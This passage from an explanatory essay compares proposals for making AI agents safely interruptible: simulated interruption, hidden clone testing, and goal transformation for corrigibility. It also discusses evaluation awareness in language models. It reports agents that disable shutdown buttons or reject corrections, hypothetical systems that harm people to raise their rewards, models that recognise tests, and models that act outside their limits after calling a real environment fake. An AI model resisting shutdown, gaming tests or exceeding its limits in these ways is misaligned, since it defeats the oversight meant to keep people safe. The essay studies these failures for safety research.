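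Conrad and colleagues flew each route twice with the same starting conditions, once with an interruption and once without. After an interruption, the drone's memory held less usable information about its task, and the risk of a collision rose. The memory keeps updating while the supervisor steers, even though the program didn't choose those maneuvers. This changes the program's first decisions after it regains control, and the drone then takes a different path, which disturbs the memory further. The researchers then tried three designs in which the program receives a signal when somebody has overridden it and processes that signal separately from the traffic data. The best one cut collisions after interruptions by 74% compared with the standard design.

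This program was not trying to avoid its supervisor, but it was still less safe after an interruption than before. Riedl and Harrison's method could make the problem worse for this kind of drone, because the drone would return to the real sky with simulated aircraft still in its memory.

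## What are the main objections, and how strong are they?

Riedl and Harrison acknowledge that they have no proof and that they tested the method on only one simple task, in which the robot had a single source of reward and could easily walk back to it.

### Getting the robot back to work

In phased restoration, one copy of the agent walks the physical robot back to its task while the other stays in the simulation. Riedl and Harrison point out that this works only if the agent's policy is already good enough to find the way. The walking copy neither learns nor explores. Suppose its value table is still so inaccurate that the highest-valued move in one cell leads to the next cell, and the highest-valued move there leads back. An ordinary learner would soon break out of the loop, because each step loses a point, which lowers the value of the move it just made. The walking copy's table never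 changes, so the robot would go back and forth until someone intervened.

Riedl and Harrison assume that interruptions will be rare enough for the agent to explore a good deal before anyone needs to press the button. This fits poorly with their own argument for having a button, since they list unsafe exploration by a partly trained robot among the dangers. A robot early in training is the most likely to need stopping and the least able to find its way back to its task. The problem looks fixable, though. The operator already controls the robot remotely and could drive it back, or the designer could train the agent in the simulation first.

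Uneven rewards would cause more trouble, because the copy running the physical robot keeps control until it earns the highest reward the agent has ever received. If the robot usually earns 10 points for a box but once earned 12 for an unusual one, it would work without learning until another such box came along, while the other copy learned from virtual boxes. A designer could accept any reward close to the maximum, but this would bring back some of the loss that phased restoration prevents.

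Riedl and Harrison also call for experiments with machine vision and approximate Q-values. A robot with a camera can't keep a table entry for every possible image, so it would need something like a neural network to estimate the values. Adjusting the network for one image also shifts its estimates for similar ones. A small error in the value of staying at work could then affect the estimates for situations the robot has never encountered.

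The most serious limit of Riedl and Harrison's proposal is its assumption that the agent can neither observe nor modify the software that redirects its sensors and motors. They offer no guarantee for an agent sophisticated enough to inspect and rewrite its own code. Arnold and Scheutz suggest a partial remedy in their own design, which runs the agent inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and puts this software in a layer underneath, where the agent has no access. The protection depends on ordinary computer security and fails if the agent finds a flaw in the virtual machine.

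### Who decides when to press the button?

Responding to Riedl's 2016 project page, Arnold and Scheutz grant for the sake of argument that his method works, but object that the operator may press the button too late. Neither Riedl nor Orseau and Armstrong explain how an operator would recognize that a system needs stopping, or how much risk would justify stopping it. An operator who waits for visible misbehavior will press the button after some of the damage has happened.

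Arnold and Scheutz give the example of a self-driving car that learns to stop recognizing pedestrians waiting at intersections. It no longer slows down for them, so it arrives sooner and earns more. Its passengers would have no reason to press a button until it sped through an intersection with people at the curb. In another example, a rescue robot whose job is to report injured people learns to injure healthy ones so it has more to report.

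They propose testing the system continually instead. At random intervals, a hidden testing layer matches a simulation to the system's current surroundings and clones the system. The original keeps working while the clone faces an ethically difficult situation in the simulation. If the clone behaves well, the testing layer deletes it. If the clone behaves badly, a simple backup program brings the physical machine to a safe state and shuts it down.

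This design avoids several of Riedl and Harrison's difficulties. Nothing the clone learns goes back into the original, and the original never has to return from a simulation. A small difference in reward between the two worlds therefore gives the original no incentive to resist. But the clone must not realize it is being tested, because it could then behave well only during the test. Arnold and Scheutz compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests from how the tester used the gas pedal and polluted less during them.

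Arnold and Scheutz's objection is right as a criticism of relying on a stop button alone. It does not count against Riedl and Harrison's narrower claim about what an agent learns from interruptions. Arnold and Scheutz also keep the button as a backup, and they mention that a system that fails their test could be left in a simulation, as Riedl proposed.

Testing a clone of the robot in a simulation could not replace the interrupt button. Riedl and Harrison want a button partly because sensors and motors fail. The clone receives simulated camera images, so it could pass every test even if the real camera had a cracked lens. If the crack kept the robot from seeing a child, somebody would still have to stop it.

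### An agent that expects to be interrupted

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different problem in *Interruptibility*, a short wiki entry from February 2017, a month before Riedl and Harrison posted their preprint. He was criticizing Orseau and Armstrong's method. He argues that it changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so an agent that foresees its first interruption could act to prevent it. He adds that a sufficiently advanced agent that knew about the interruptibility code would have no reason to keep it.

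Yudkowsky summarizes the method as updating the agent as if it had received the reward it expected before the interruption. This describes Orseau and Armstrong's method only loosely, because they leave the rewards unchanged, but it fits Riedl and Harrison's simulation fairly well. Whether his criticism also applies to Riedl and Harrison has to be inferred, and the answer depends on what the agent is trying to achieve.

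Suppose the agent plans ahead but cares only about its reward signal. It foresees that somebody will press the button and move it into a simulation, where it will keep receiving reward. If the simulation is accurate, the agent gains nothing by preventing this. Foresight may even help, because the agent doesn't need to go through an interruption to learn that it loses nothing.

An agent that wants real boxes on a real shelf would disable the button that moves it into the simulation. Virtual boxes have no value to it, however many points they bring, and it would notice that interruptions reduce its real work. In the grid world, interruptions reduced the real work of the robot with the simulated button by about a quarter.

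The agent might discover what it lost during an interruption even if nobody told it about the simulation. The grid world task doesn't change the environment, so the agent finds the blue cell as it left it. But a robot that remembered stacking ten boxes during an interruption would come back to a shelf without them. Riedl and Harrison's procedure matches the reward at the moment of return but doesn't make the real world match what the agent did in the virtual one. The operator could add the missing boxes by hand, but would then be doing the robot's work.

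Yudkowsky's point about reflection matches Riedl and Harrison's warning about agents that can rewrite their code. Neither argument applies to the agent Riedl and Harrison tested, which uses a table of values and does not plan. Yudkowsky says the same about interruptibility in general, which he treats as a problem for systems that repeat whatever worked last time. His objection is strong for an agent that pursues outcomes in the world and understands its own situation, and a more accurate simulation would not answer it.

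### Changing the goal instead

If the problem is what the agent wants, a designer could try to change that. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to rewrite an agent's goal so that the agent knowingly accepts corrections. The paper concerns updates, in which the developers replace the agent's goal with another, and treats shutdown as an update that gives the agent the goal of shutting down immediately.

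In this method, the agent chooses with every action whether to accept or reject any update that arrives. It loses nothing by rejecting, so it has no reason to put effort into sabotage. The agent then predicts how much total reward each action would bring if it rejected all updates. It receives that prediction as an immediate reward whether or not it rejects them, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Its discount factor for these new rewards is 0, so it ignores whatever it might lose later by accepting.

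Suppose, with made-up numbers, that finishing a task earns an agent 10 points, disabling the off switch first subtracts 1, and accepting a stop signal adds a bonus of 0.5. A human will send a stop signal before the agent has finished.

| The agent's choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task and reject the stop signal | 10 | 10 |
| Disable the switch and reject stop signals | 9 | 9 |
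| Disable the switch and accept stop signals | 9 | 9.5 |
| Do the task and accept the stop signal | 0 | 10.5 |

The transformation changes accepting the signal from the agent's worst choice to its best by giving the agent credit for the task it would have finished. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that places no value on avoiding updates for its own sake. The agent also performs as well as before until an update arrives, provided its surroundings don't depend on which goal it has. But the agent has no reason to avoid sabotage that doesn't set back its goal, so designers must ensure that disrupting the update channel would do so.

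Hudson tested the method in two grid worlds. One was based on the interruption test by Leike and colleagues. In it, the agent had to cross two tiles to reach its goal, and each tile shut it down 90% of the time. One tile stood for a legitimate shutdown command and the other for an illegitimate one. The agent could disable either tile by pressing a button, and could also reject the legitimate command. Hudson wanted the agent to disable only the illegitimate tile.

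With both tiles active, the agent with the transformed goal accepted the legitimate shutdown in 57 of 64 training runs, about as many as the 90% chance allows. A standard agent accepted it in 4 runs, and an agent given a large reward for shutting down accepted it in only 6. An agent that had no option to reject the command never accepted it, and in 40 runs it pressed the button that disabled the legitimate tile. This is the big red button problem again, because the agent couldn't refuse to stop and so learned to prevent the signal.

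In the other grid world, the agent earned a point for each fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit was under supervision, and picking it usually triggered an update that would make the agent pick only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, the standard agent picked the supervised fruit and rejected about 95% of the updates. The agent that couldn't reject updates mostly avoided supervised fruit, picking an average of 0.3 pieces per trial, compared with 7.8 for the standard agent. The agent with the transformed goal picked fruit whether or not it was supervised and accepted about 98% of the updates. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well where fruit was plentiful, but less well where it was scarcer.

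Unlike Riedl and Harrison's method, Hudson's has an answer to Yudkowsky's objection, because the agent can know all about the update and still prefer to accept it. Hudson argues that the agent also has no incentive to tamper with its own goal, because it receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out.

The experiments do not cover a robot that somebody steers aside for a minute and then sends back to work. A designer could perhaps treat this as two updates, one to a goal of standing still and one back to the original goal, but Hudson did not test that. The agent also has to learn what would happen if it refused a correction. Hudson suggests letting some refusals take effect during training, which would be too dangerous to try with a real robot near a child. Hudson also acknowledges that an agent that accepts every correction may still do permanent damage before anyone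 sends one, which is the objection Arnold and Scheutz raise to the button.

### Can the agent tell that it is in a simulation?

Riedl and Harrison expected graphics to become so good that an agent could not tell a rendering from reality. Recent language models are getting better at a related skill, recognizing when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested.

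OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes findings from two outside testers. Apollo Research found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. When the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks, the model often considered that its environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it.

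According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

Apollo's percentages show how often a model says it suspects a test while being tested. Measuring how well it can tell tests from real use would also require knowing how often it says this in real use, since a model that always suspected a test would score 100% without being able to tell the two apart. The figures could also be too low, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

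This evidence counts against Arnold and Scheutz's proposal. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehavior was not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned, given its high awareness and the short time for testing. The same doubt would apply to a clone that passed an ethics test.

This evidence applies less directly to Riedl and Harrison's robot, and any link is an inference, since neither OpenAI nor its testers discuss robots. A language model can notice a contrived story or an implausible file, but a robot would have to notice that a box slid too easily or that a shadow fell the wrong way, which the tests of language models did not measure. The robot also stays in a copy of the room where it was already working, which should arouse less suspicion than a situation invented to test it.

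Riedl and Harrison allow the robot to see the human press the button. An agent that knew how the button worked could conclude that everything after the press was simulated, even if the graphics were flawless. Arnold and Scheutz warn that the risk of manipulation is much greater when a system can perceive what triggers the simulation, which is one reason their tests start without an external button.

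Knowing about the simulation gives a Q-learning agent no reason to resist being moved into it, because its reward stays the same. The danger comes from an agent that knows about the simulation and also has a goal that concerns the real world. Yudkowsky's objection applies to this kind of agent.

### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

The opposite error, mistaking a real environment for a simulated one, may be more dangerous. According to OpenAI's system card, other developers' models wrongly stated in earlier security incidents that parts of their environment were simulated, then acted outside the limits of their task. The AI Security Institute could not yet tell how much Astra's own suspicions influenced its behavior, but warned that Astra might likewise call a realistic environment fake and then act outside its limits.

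Riedl and Harrison's method could encourage a similar mistake, though this too is an inference. It regularly moves the robot into a simulation that is meant to be indistinguishable from reality. At the rate of interruption in the grid world, a robot that had lost track of the button would be right to put the chance that the person in front of it was virtual at about one in four.

For an agent that only pursues reward, this uncertainty is harmless as long as hitting a virtual person loses it as many points as hitting a real one. The simulation therefore has to model both the risk of a collision and its penalty accurately, because the virtual robot may continue the action that made the operator press the button. If the virtual child steps aside more reliably than a real one, or if the designer forgets the penalty, the agent will learn that continuing earns more reward. Phased restoration will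 then transfer what it learned to the physical robot.
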